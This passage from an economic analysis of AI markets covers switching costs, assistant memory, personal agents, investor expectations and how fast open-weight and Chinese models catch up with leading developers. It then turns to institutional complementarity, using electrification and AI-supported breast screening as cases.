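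Many software developers can also switch providers easily. Several providers accept requests in much the same format as OpenAI, so a program may need only a new address, access key and model name. Instructions in plain English carry over better than code in a proprietary language would. The developer still has to test the new model, since two models can respond differently to the same instructions.

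Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, show how fast customers can move when switching is easy. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, reports that the phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025 and within 12 months accounted for nearly a fifth of the text that OpenRouter's customers processed. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and it was in OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month. Neither company had an established base of AI customers. But OpenRouter's customers have already chosen a service that makes switching easy, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. A bank that has spent a year getting one supplier through its security checks will switch much more slowly.

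Legal rules can have stronger coordination effects than AI products do. Suppose 30 countries accept the same safety report from AI developers. A country that demands a different report imposes extra work on its own companies and may wait longer for new models. It might therefore keep accepting the common report even if its regulators prefer another.

### Does memory lock users in?

The usually proposed source of strong lock-in is an assistant's memory of its user. Brcic (2025), in *The Memory Wars*, calls it the most potent lock-in mechanism so far created. On this account, an assistant that knows someone's projects, preferences and style gives better answers to shorter prompts, so the person uses it more and it remembers more about them, until leaving it would feel like losing part of their own mind.

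Brcic names this "Network Effect 2.0" and suggests that an assistant's value rises faster than the number of memories it holds, because it can combine them. One hundred memories form 4,950 pairs and 200 form 19,900, about four times as many. But most pairs, such as someone's shoe size and the deadline of their tax return, are of little use together. It seems more likely that the first few dozen facts provide most of the value and later ones add less.

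The name is also misleading, because one person's memory is a switching cost for that person and doesn't benefit anyone else. Farrell and Klemperer point out that switching costs give a seller power over a buyer who has already bought from it, while network effects give it power over other buyers.

Brcic relies mainly on conceptual argument and personal experience, and acknowledges that researchers still have to measure switching costs, for instance by timing how long users take to do equally well on a new platform. ChatGPT's memory has improved in the meantime. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reported that its success rate at retrieving facts about a user rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and then 82.8%, while its score for taking preferences into account rose from 31.4% to 71.3%.

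Not all of these improvements favour lock-in. ChatGPT now stores its memories of a user as a prose profile, under headings such as work and travel, which any other model could read if the user copied it across. OpenAI also notes that saved memories become wrong or irrelevant over time, so an assistant with five years of history may have only a modest advantage over one with six months.

A rough calculation shows when memory would keep a user from switching assistants. Suppose the memory is worth $10 a month to the user, and a new assistant needs three months to rebuild it at a steady pace. The user then loses about $15 by switching. If the new assistant is otherwise worth $5 a month more and keeps that lead for a year, the user gains $60, which easily covers the loss. If the old assistant catches up after two months, the user gains only $10 and would do better to stay.

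Rapid progress can therefore make a small switching cost a stronger deterrent, because no rival stays ahead long enough for the user to recover it. Portability weakens this effect. If the user can transfer half the memory, the initial gap is half as large and closes in half the time, so the loss falls by three quarters, to $3.75. The user would then switch even for a two-month lead. Brcic recommends a legal right to take one's memory to another provider, and by this calculation, even an imperfect transfer would remove most of the lock-in.

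### Personal agents

Agents that act for their users are a harder case than chatbots. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, can access a user's email, logins and calendar, as Parvez (2026) described in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*. A Dot can watch ongoing work in the background, update a presentation when plans change or prepare a food order for approval. Its user can write rules about which actions need permission and reach the same agent through Slack or Microsoft Teams.

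Someone who leaves such an agent loses their profile and has to reconnect every account, rewrite the rules and learn how far to trust the replacement. They may not remember everything the old agent did, and may notice a missed task only when, for example, a bill goes unpaid.

Still, most of the underlying records are in the user's email, calendar and work accounts, not in the agent. A new agent with access to the same accounts can reconstruct much of the old one's information about the user, and the user could ask the old one to write a handover note. Lock-in would be much stronger if the companies that run those accounts shut out rival agents. Google, Microsoft and Meta build agents and also run services that people already depend on, so control over access to the accounts may matter more than the quality of an agent's memory. A direct network effect could also appear if agents came to book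 meetings or settle prices with one another over a private network, although an agent that can send ordinary email doesn't need to belong to one.

The market for personal agents was still open to newcomers in late 2026. OpenAI had the best-known chatbot and had pioneered agents that operate a browser, but SpaceX and Meta launched personal agents first, according to The Information's *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot, Mulls Response to Meta’s Muse*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026) reported that Meta's Muse came out on 8 September and reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps. ChatGPT's stored memories evidently didn't stop large numbers of people from trying a rival. But the chart measures only downloads, and many of the people who tried Muse may have kept using ChatGPT as well.

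Companies seem to think that early users are worth subsidizing. OpenAI didn't count the first month of Dot use against eligible customers' allowances. Farrell and Klemperer describe introductory offers as a normal way to compete for customers who will later be locked in. OpenAI may also have wanted feedback. Dots used so much computing power that OpenAI could not offer them to everyone at first. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month only in December, after making its models more efficient. Before that, individual subscribers needed a $100 plan.

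### How belief brings in money and people

Investors' expectations affect which product wins, because a developer with cheaper capital can subsidise more early users. The sociologist Robert Merton called a belief that makes itself true a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the standard example, which Jedlička (2026) retells in *Why do we need social singularity?*, customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound.

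Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At its valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the existing owners gave up roughly 5% of the company. At a third of that valuation, they would have given up about 16% to raise the same amount. Because investors expect Anthropic to do well, it can buy more computing power for each share it sells, which makes it more likely to do well.

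OpenAI had the opposite experience. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company sought in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, cut the target to $20 billion and was still struggling to reach it in December. Forlini cites a forecast that OpenAI would use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. At that rate, $20 billion would last a little over five months. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI".

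Investors also had financial and commercial reasons for their choice, so this was not purely a case of self-fulfilling belief. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, more than Anthropic had lost in its whole history. In September, OpenAI had told investors to expect annualised revenue of $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month earlier. Anthropic had already gained ground with business customers. Expectations probably widened a gap between the two companies that their products and finances had already created.

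Recruits respond to expectations too, particularly when part of their pay is in shares. During 2026 Anthropic hired co-founders of OpenAI and xAI and the head of Microsoft's AI platform, according to Haranas. Anthropic's share sale created hundreds of millionaires. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. These explanations could spread the belief that good people choose Anthropic, though they could also help rivals fix whatever put the recruits off.

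Shares become less attractive to recruits as a company's value grows. An early employee's shares can rise a hundredfold, but a company already worth $1.5 trillion has to reach $3 trillion for a new recruit's shares to double. People who came for the money are also likely to leave first if the price falls. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*, reports that Amodei worried in August that some employees were joining for the wrong reasons.

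Governments can make their expectations come true by easing permits for the companies they think will win, buying those companies' products and denying chips to foreign rivals. Jedlička notes that the current American administration regards the alliance of technology companies, financiers and agencies around AI as critical to national leadership, while China is putting vast state resources into AI research. Gul describes the American frontier as largely a contest among three companies, but counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. People can therefore keep believing that China will stay close to the frontier even if any one Chinese firm fails.

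Expectations of victory also create opponents, which Jedlička thinks many forecasts of AI's effects overlook. A country that expects to depend on another country's AI has a reason to pay for its own chips and models, as China did with Huawei. At home, a company that looks unbeatable attracts regulators' attention. AI shares were falling late in 2026 partly because investors feared tighter regulation after the Democrats won the November midterm elections.

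### When expectations turn

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public model. DeepSeek had reported a very low training cost for the model it was built on. Investors began to doubt that leading in AI would require so many expensive chips. Gul estimates that American technology shares lost $1 trillion in value, and Nvidia alone lost almost $600 billion in a single day.

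No data centre had closed and no large customer had left. The shock did little lasting damage to investment. The four largest cloud investors spent far more in 2026 than in 2025, and they could pay for most of this spending from their own profits, so a lower share price didn't stop them from building. A developer that needs new outside money every few months is much more exposed to such a shock.

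Expectations are the least stable of Arthur's four sources because they leave nothing behind when they change. A developer that falls out of favour still has its data centres, its engineers' skills and its working plugins. But in the two-firm example, customers could start expecting firm 2 to win without any change in costs or quality, and firm 1's profit of 225 would then go to firm 2. In practice, existing users would slow such a reversal.

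Funding can reverse even faster. Suppose a developer needs $20 billion to pay for chips it has ordered, and ten investors could each supply $2 billion. Each will invest only if it expects the other nine to, since a half-funded developer would fail. News that makes them doubt that the others will invest can end the funding even if all ten still like the company. Anthropic's first day of trading shows how little investors agreed about its value. The shares were offered at $83 and opened at $111.50, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed at just over $97.

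### What fixes expectations in place

A favourable belief lasts longer if its beneficiaries turn it into something that doesn't depend on it. Money is the simplest case, because a company can spend it on assets that remain useful when opinion changes. Anthropic, for example, will keep the $81.3 billion even if its share price halves.

Long contracts also help sustain expectations about supply. Anthropic's compute commitments of roughly $800 billion give it a claim on future chips and give its suppliers a reason to want it to survive. But the share sale covers only about a tenth of that sum, and most of the rest has to come from future customers and investors. If those customers and investors lose confidence, the suppliers may have to choose between renegotiating and holding a claim on a company that can't pay. Such contracts can therefore sustain expectations through a bad quarter, but probably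 not through several bad years.

Standards last longer because they don't depend on continued confidence in a particular company. App makers that support a shared protocol will keep supporting it as long as most agents use it, whichever agent is most popular. A developer that controls a private standard gets the same protection for itself, so the largest firm often has the least interest in sharing a standard.

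A law can set everyone's expectations at once. If a statute required every agent to support a common format for exporting memory by a certain date, app makers and users could prepare for it without guessing what the others would do. This works only if people expect the government to enforce the statute and the next legislature to keep it. Companies that expect a repeal will put off complying, which leaves the rule with fewer defenders.

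## How fast followers catch up with leading AI developers

Rivals keep catching up with the leading AI developer within months, although scale, user data, know-how and favourable expectations should all help it pull away. In Arthur's adoption model, an option that gets far enough ahead wins every new user, so its lead keeps growing. One such rival, the Chinese company Moonshot, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot then published the model's weights (its parameters).

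Followers keep catching up with leading AI developers, which shouldn't happen if returns increase as strongly as lock-in requires. This is a serious objection to much of the reasoning about durable leads. But the size of the lag depends a lot on how people measure it, and even a short lag rules out only some kinds of lock-in.

### What a lag measures

Most estimates measure a follower's lag by looking back to when the leaders first had a model as good as the follower's best one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between the release of an open model's weights and the first day the public could use an equally good closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no better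 open model had appeared. The lag grows daily and drops when a better open model comes out, so launch-day figures make followers look closer than they usually are.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over many days. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better on its capabilities index. The average lag was four months. It would have been six if Epoch AI had required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, so counting statistical ties as catching up shortens the estimate by a third.

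The choice of tests matters even more. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, just after its July launch, was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the first index, and developers can improve these skills fairly directly by training on similar problems. The second index accounts for how hard each test is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones.

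Government testers estimate longer lags. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. It had earlier put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyberattack skills and puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a later estimate of six to seven months.

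| Follower | Period or date | Lag behind the best public models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models | From 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |
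| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight models, cyber tasks only | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models, cyber tasks only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The first and third rows look inconsistent, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open model that briefly matched the best closed model in 2024, partly explains the difference. The methods also differ. The three-month figure averages over levels of ability and counts statistical ties as catching up, while the seven-month figure averages over days and includes a long stretch when no Chinese model could match GPT-4.

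The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates, and the earlier one had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

All these figures may be too low for work that doesn't resemble a public test. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems.

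The gap in cyberattack skills was also wide. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 browser vulnerabilities, the best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts. If AISI's lag estimates are roughly right, no open model could have done that a year earlier.

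### The same ability for less money

Followers also make existing abilities much cheaper. AISI compared costs, at the developers' advertised prices, on tasks that an open model and an older closed model both solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The price of the same work fell by a factor of about 2.5 in the first case and 45 in the second. Tasks that both models always solve are probably the easier ones, and an advertised price may be below what the service costs to provide.

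*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common fear among investors that AI models will become a commodity, a product that buyers choose mainly on price. Rapid catch-up can make leading unprofitable even if no rival overtakes the leader. In the earlier example, a developer sells two billion units a year and has one year to recover $5 billion, so it must earn $2.50 a unit above the serving cost. If rivals match its model and push the price down to that cost after only four months, it must earn $7.50 a unit above the serving cost during those months.

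This hasn't happened yet. Anthropic's revenue was well above its computing costs in the first half of 2026. Cloutier and colleagues put its annualised revenue above $65 billion in August, even though they thought GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding tasks by then. One likely reason is the shortage of computing capacity. Another is that small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without an error 61% of the time, while one that is right 98% of the time does so only 36% of the time. Customers who want to hand over a whole day's work may therefore pay much more for the more reliable model.

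### How followers catch up

Followers have managed all this with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A source of efficiency can narrow such a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

Published research and staff moves help both followers and leaders. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, partly because they knew it was possible. But leaders read followers' papers too, and they can pay researchers more. A follower that knows the leader's method must still run the training, which may take three months, and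 the leader keeps advancing during that time.

Cheaper hardware explains very little of how followers catch up within a few months. If chips deliver 30% more computing per dollar each year, waiting four months cuts the cost of a training run by only about 8%. Epoch AI guesses that DeepSeek's R1, released about four months after o1, took a tenth of o1's training compute. Most of that saving must have come from better methods or from learning from other models.

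Developers usually learn from other models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Distillation doesn't take much data, since developers can distil R1 with about four billion tokens (the fragments of words that models process). MiniMax may have been able to collect 100 billion tokens from Claude.

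Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a published Alibaba model with seven billion parameters, the small model scored 92.8% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%. On graduate-level science questions, it scored only 49.1%, compared with R1's 71.5%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

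Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives most weight to release timing, rather than distillation, in explaining how followers catch up. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 by greatly extending the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes and failures. Answers copied through distillation can't replace the practice tasks or the infrastructure to run them at scale. Chinese developers may be buying many of the same practice tasks as American ones, from the same American data companies, though this rests partly on rumour.

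Open weights also help followers, because one developer can build on what another has published. The Alibaba model that DeepSeek used was a free starting point. Cloutier and colleagues think catching up happens in cycles, in which a leader jumps ahead with a breakthrough and the others work out how it did so. They identify three eras, based on scaling, reasoning and agents, and find that the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. With three eras, the halving has been observed only twice. By the time followers match the first model of an era, the leader has usually improved on it.

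### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

When a leader doubles its pace, as in the earlier example, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability doubles. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, which corresponded to 8 points on its index, or 2 points a month. At double that pace, a four-month lag would be 16 points.

There was no sign of this up to May 2026. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the gap, 3.5 months and 7 points, also works out to 2 points a month. But since then, METR has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, but added that "the months are denser now".

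If followers stay the same number of months behind, the gap in capability widens when progress speeds up. A study described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* measured how long human experts would need for the cyberattack tasks that AI can do. That length doubled every 5.7 months, and open models were also about 5.7 months behind, so they could handle tasks about half as long as the leading models could. If the length doubled twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, open models could handle tasks only about a quarter as long.

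How much a follower's lag matters depends on what people use the models for. Some jobs have a fixed level of difficulty, and a follower that reaches that level can do them however far ahead the leader is. For instance, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. It would not help the victims that closed models are better at this. But in a contest such as research or trading, the distance to the leader can decide who wins, so a follower's position may worsen even if its lag in months stays the same.

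### Depending on the leader's releases

A follower that relies on distillation can learn only from models it can access. If it could always reach 90% of the ability of the best model on sale, it would never overtake that model, and it would stop improving if the leader stopped selling its best models. The short lag between leader and follower would then be partly a result of the leader's sales policy.

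Followers don't depend that heavily on copying the leaders' models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which would be hard to achieve by imitation alone. Followers may depend more on copying in other fields. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation may explain why the model was so weak at cyberattacks. This is plausible because the public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against such requests, so followers have less to copy.

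Measured lags also leave out models that only the leader's employees can use. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff gained access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The public got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, about 15 weeks later. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which outscored Fable 5 on Raschka's index, came out five months after Fable 5 but more than eight months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. The early version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic later described, so eight months is closer to an upper limit. The public lag is the right measure for customers choosing a supplier, but the private lag matters more for judging who gains most from AI that does AI research, because the leader can use a model to help develop its successor long before selling it.

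### Developers that stop publishing

Followers choose whether to publish their models' weights, and several have begun withholding some of them. In April 2026 Alibaba and Z.ai both launched models that customers could use only through the companies' own services. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the change to the companies' need to make money. Chang's *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI* reported that Meta was moving the same way, less than two years after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay calling open-source AI the path forward.

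Alibaba had kept Max, its best line of models, closed since January 2025, but in August 2026 it published the weights of a Max model for the first time. It is hard to charge for access to a model when a better one is free to download. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* links the decision to other Chinese companies' success in winning customers with cheap, open models.

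Competition thus leads followers to keep releasing open models, but only while there are several of them and all trail the leader. A company that takes the lead has more to protect and may close its models, and a government can forbid publication. Existing copies would still work, but they would fall further behind the leading models. If nobody released a better open model after Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag would be about 15 months by December 2027.

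These decisions also affect how long legal rules work. A government can restrict a dangerous ability by supervising the few companies that have it, since they can monitor users and withdraw a model. Supervision stops working once someone publishes equally capable weights, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. AISI therefore treats the lag as preparation time for defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. This gave defenders slightly more time. A settlement between Washington and a few American developers can't control an ability for long if companies elsewhere reach it within months and publish their weights. A lasting settlement would have to include those companies or their governments.

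### Which kinds of lock-in the evidence rules out

The evidence is strongest against the claim that one developer has locked in the market. OpenAI had a clear lead in 2023. In December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on Raschka's index, and an open model from a much smaller company had matched a three-month-old Anthropic model. Any advantages OpenAI gained from its early scale, users and reputation weren't enough to keep it in front. A future leader could still keep its lead if automated research gives it an advantage that rivals can't copy or buy.

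The evidence is less clear on whether a small group of companies is locked in. Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon have all come close to the frontier, so the leaders can't stop others from selling products that are nearly as good. But Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to about the end of 2025 came from the United States, and a constant lag is what we would expect to see if the same few companies stayed ahead indefinitely. Epoch AI also considers compute the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and doubts that followers can fully make up for having ten times less. The evidence suggests that the leaders can't keep any given level of ability to themselves for long, but it doesn't show that they will lose their lead.

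Catching up probably makes lock-in to large-scale AI itself more likely, and is no evidence against it. Moonshot and Z.ai sell the same kind of product as OpenAI and Anthropic, so a business that switches between them still depends on AI after changing supplier. Lower prices give more businesses a reason to reorganise their work around these models, and having several suppliers removes one of the main reasons to hesitate, the fear of depending on a single company. In Arthur's model, the developers would count as rival brands of one technology, and every customer any of them wins adds to that technology's lead over doing the work without it.

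## Institutions that come to depend on AI and on one another

A business that wanted to give up AI altogether might need different staff, a different insurance policy and the consent of a regulator that has come to expect AI. Social scientists call institutions that fit together this way complementary. They can keep one another in place, as the paired colours do in Page's urn model.

### When no single reform pays

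Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, call activities complements if doing more of some of them raises the returns to doing more of the others. If f is the payoff and x and y are any two combinations of choices, the condition is

f(x) − f(x ∧ y) ≤ f(x ∨ y) − f(y)

Here x ∧ y takes the lower of the two values for each choice, and x ∨ y takes the higher. In words, increasing some choices is worth at least as much when the others are high as when they are low.

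Suppose a country can keep or replace two institutions, the way firms raise money and the way they employ people. The payoffs are:

| | Old employment system | New employment system |
|---|---|---|
| Old financial system | 10 | 7 |
| New financial system | 7 | 14 |

Changing either institution alone loses 3, but once one has changed, changing the other gains 7. A reformer who tries one change at a time will reject both, although together they would gain 4. Milgrom and Roberts think this is why reforms of such systems so often fail. Changing everything at once is difficult, so reformers go step by step, results get worse, and they give up. Companies abroad that copied single Japanese business practices mostly had limited success, while some that adopted many at once did well. Milgrom and Roberts suggest, in a passage quoted in *Complementaries in the Age of the App* (2012), that changing such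 a system may need central direction.

The economist Masahiko Aoki applied the idea to institutions that different people control. In *Institutional complementarities in the dynamic comparative analysis of capitalism*, Amable (2015) explains that Aoki treated institutions as strategies in a game, where the best strategy in one area depends on what people do in another. Aoki's main example was Japan, where employees worked in teams and outside investors couldn't see how much they produced. If output fell too low, the firm's main bank could take control and break up the team, which gave everyone a reason to work hard. Nobody designed this combination, since employers set up long-term careers early in the twentieth century to reduce staff turnover, and the main-bank system came after the Second World War.

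The political scientists Peter Hall and David Soskice extended the argument to whole economies. In Germany, secure jobs made it worthwhile to learn skills that only one industry used, and patient investors allowed firms to keep those workers through bad years. American workers learned more general skills, which suited a country where firms hired and fired easily and investors watched current profits. Hall and Gingerich tested the theory statistically on rich countries in *Varieties of Capitalism and Institutional Complementarities in the Political Economy* (2009), and concluded that judging a reform in one area accurately requires considering the others.

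Complementarity links different institutions, whereas a network effect links users of the same thing, such as a telephone. A hospital's diagnostic software can become more valuable when a court changes its rules on negligence, even if no other hospital buys the software. A rival can overcome a network effect by winning over enough users, but breaking a complementarity requires changing a different institution, often one the reformer doesn't control.

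Complementary systems can also break down quickly. If a crisis forces one institution in the table to change, the payoff drops to 7, and everyone then has a reason to change the other one too. Amable sees this danger in Germany's recent history. Industry-wide wage bargaining declined, the ties between banks and industry dissolved, and employers campaigned to dismantle the old system of labour relations. Hall and Soskice's theory had implied that global competition would make German firms defend the model that had made them successful, but the links between these institutions did not restore the old balance. Complementarity therefore protects a system well while people can still call off a reform, but poorly once one institution has changed for good.

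Most institutions fit with more than one other. North called the resulting network, in a phrase Pierson quotes, "the interdependent web of an institutional matrix". The network is harder to change than a single institution, partly because each additional institution adds another body that has to agree. If a reform needs two bodies to act in the same year, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so, the reform has a 25% chance. If it needs five, the chance is about 3%.

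### Why electric power took forty years

When a new technology arrives, institutions usually still fit the old one, so complementarity works against the new technology at first. The economic historian Paul David described this in a 1990 paper on the electric dynamo. Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

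Factory layout was a large part of the problem. A single steam engine drove a whole production line through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked their workshops on several floors around the engine. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, factory owners at first kept this system and only replaced the steam engine with an electric one. Rebuilding didn't pay while the old plant still worked. They didn't widely adopt "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor, until the 1920s.

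In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) found that the energy savings from electrification mattered less than the additional output factories got from the same labour and capital. New management methods and the economic conditions of the 1920s also contributed to the gains. By then, complementarity protected electricity, because a factory that had arranged its machines in the order of the work could not go back to steam without rebuilding again.

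In David's account, the pace at which electric motors spread depended heavily on how long the old factories remained serviceable. AI software can spread faster because it runs on computers that most offices already have. Like the old factories, though, people's careers, long contracts and laws take a long time to replace.

### How breast screening could come to depend on AI

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. A hospital that buys AI software saves labour only if its programme also stops requiring two radiologists for every mammogram.

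Lång and colleagues (2023) tested such a change in a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women, which they describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. One radiologist read most scans, and two read those that the AI had rated as the highest risk. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found at least as many cancers. If a health service adopted the new rule everywhere, other institutions could adapt to it one by one:

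1. Hospitals leave radiology posts unfilled, since they need fewer readers.
2. Training programmes shrink, and new radiologists rarely read a scan without AI.
3. Courts often judge doctors by what competent colleagues would have done. Once most colleagues use AI, a doctor who misses a tumour without it becomes harder to defend.
4. Insurers notice this and charge more to hospitals that don't use AI.
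5. The health service lowers its payment per scan to match the cheaper method, and the regulator bases its quality checks on the software's records.

Suppose the AI misses one kind of tumour. Returning to two readers would require about 79% more reading than the hospitals' staff now do, and new radiologists take years to train. The payment per scan wouldn't cover the extra work, and a hospital that went back alone would also pay more for insurance. Every step made sense to the people who took it, but hospitals, medical schools, insurers and the health service would have to act together to reverse the result.

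Doctors may also lose some of the skill they would need to work without AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find precancerous growths. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues more broadly that institutions last only if they keep people who can understand, repair and govern their systems. On that view, much of what looks like efficiency comes from using up abilities the institution will need later.

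These changes would make AI hard to remove from breast screening, but they would not necessarily protect any particular developer. If the rules allow any system that passes a standard test, a hospital can switch suppliers without changing its staffing, insurance or fees. If the regulator approves one version of one product, and each rival needs years of trials to get the same approval, the developer gains a strong market position. Such approval could also keep an outdated model in use after its developer has built a much better one.

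### How much depends on AI in late 2026

Most American institutions seem to be at an early stage of this process. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 37% of surveyed companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown.

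An employee who asks a chatbot to improve an email twice a month could stop tomorrow with almost no disruption. Many firms have probably adopted AI without reorganizing their work around it, like the factories that swapped one engine for another and kept the belts. If so, complementarity still slows AI adoption in most of the economy more than it protects AI from removal, and governments can still change how institutions use AI without rebuilding much else.

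Software development is probably the main exception, since many firms there have already reorganised their work around coding agents. Averages can also hide dependence in important places. If only a few payment processors used AI to detect fraud, they would barely affect the Census Bureau's figure, but many shops would have trouble if the AI stopped working. Surveys of who uses AI can't detect this dependence. It would be better to ask organisations how long they could keep operating without AI and what they would have to rebuild.

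### AI as a way out of old systems

AI can also help institutions escape older dependencies. Many banks and public agencies still run programs written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. The programs remain in use partly because other software, printed forms and office routines rely on them, and partly because few programmers can still read them. An AI model can read the old code, describe what it does, write a modern version and run both on the same cases to see whether the results match.

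*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) covers a related task, updating Google's own code. Three developers carried out 39 migrations over a year. AI generated about 74% of the 595 code changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations. Models have improved greatly since then, so the savings today are probably larger.

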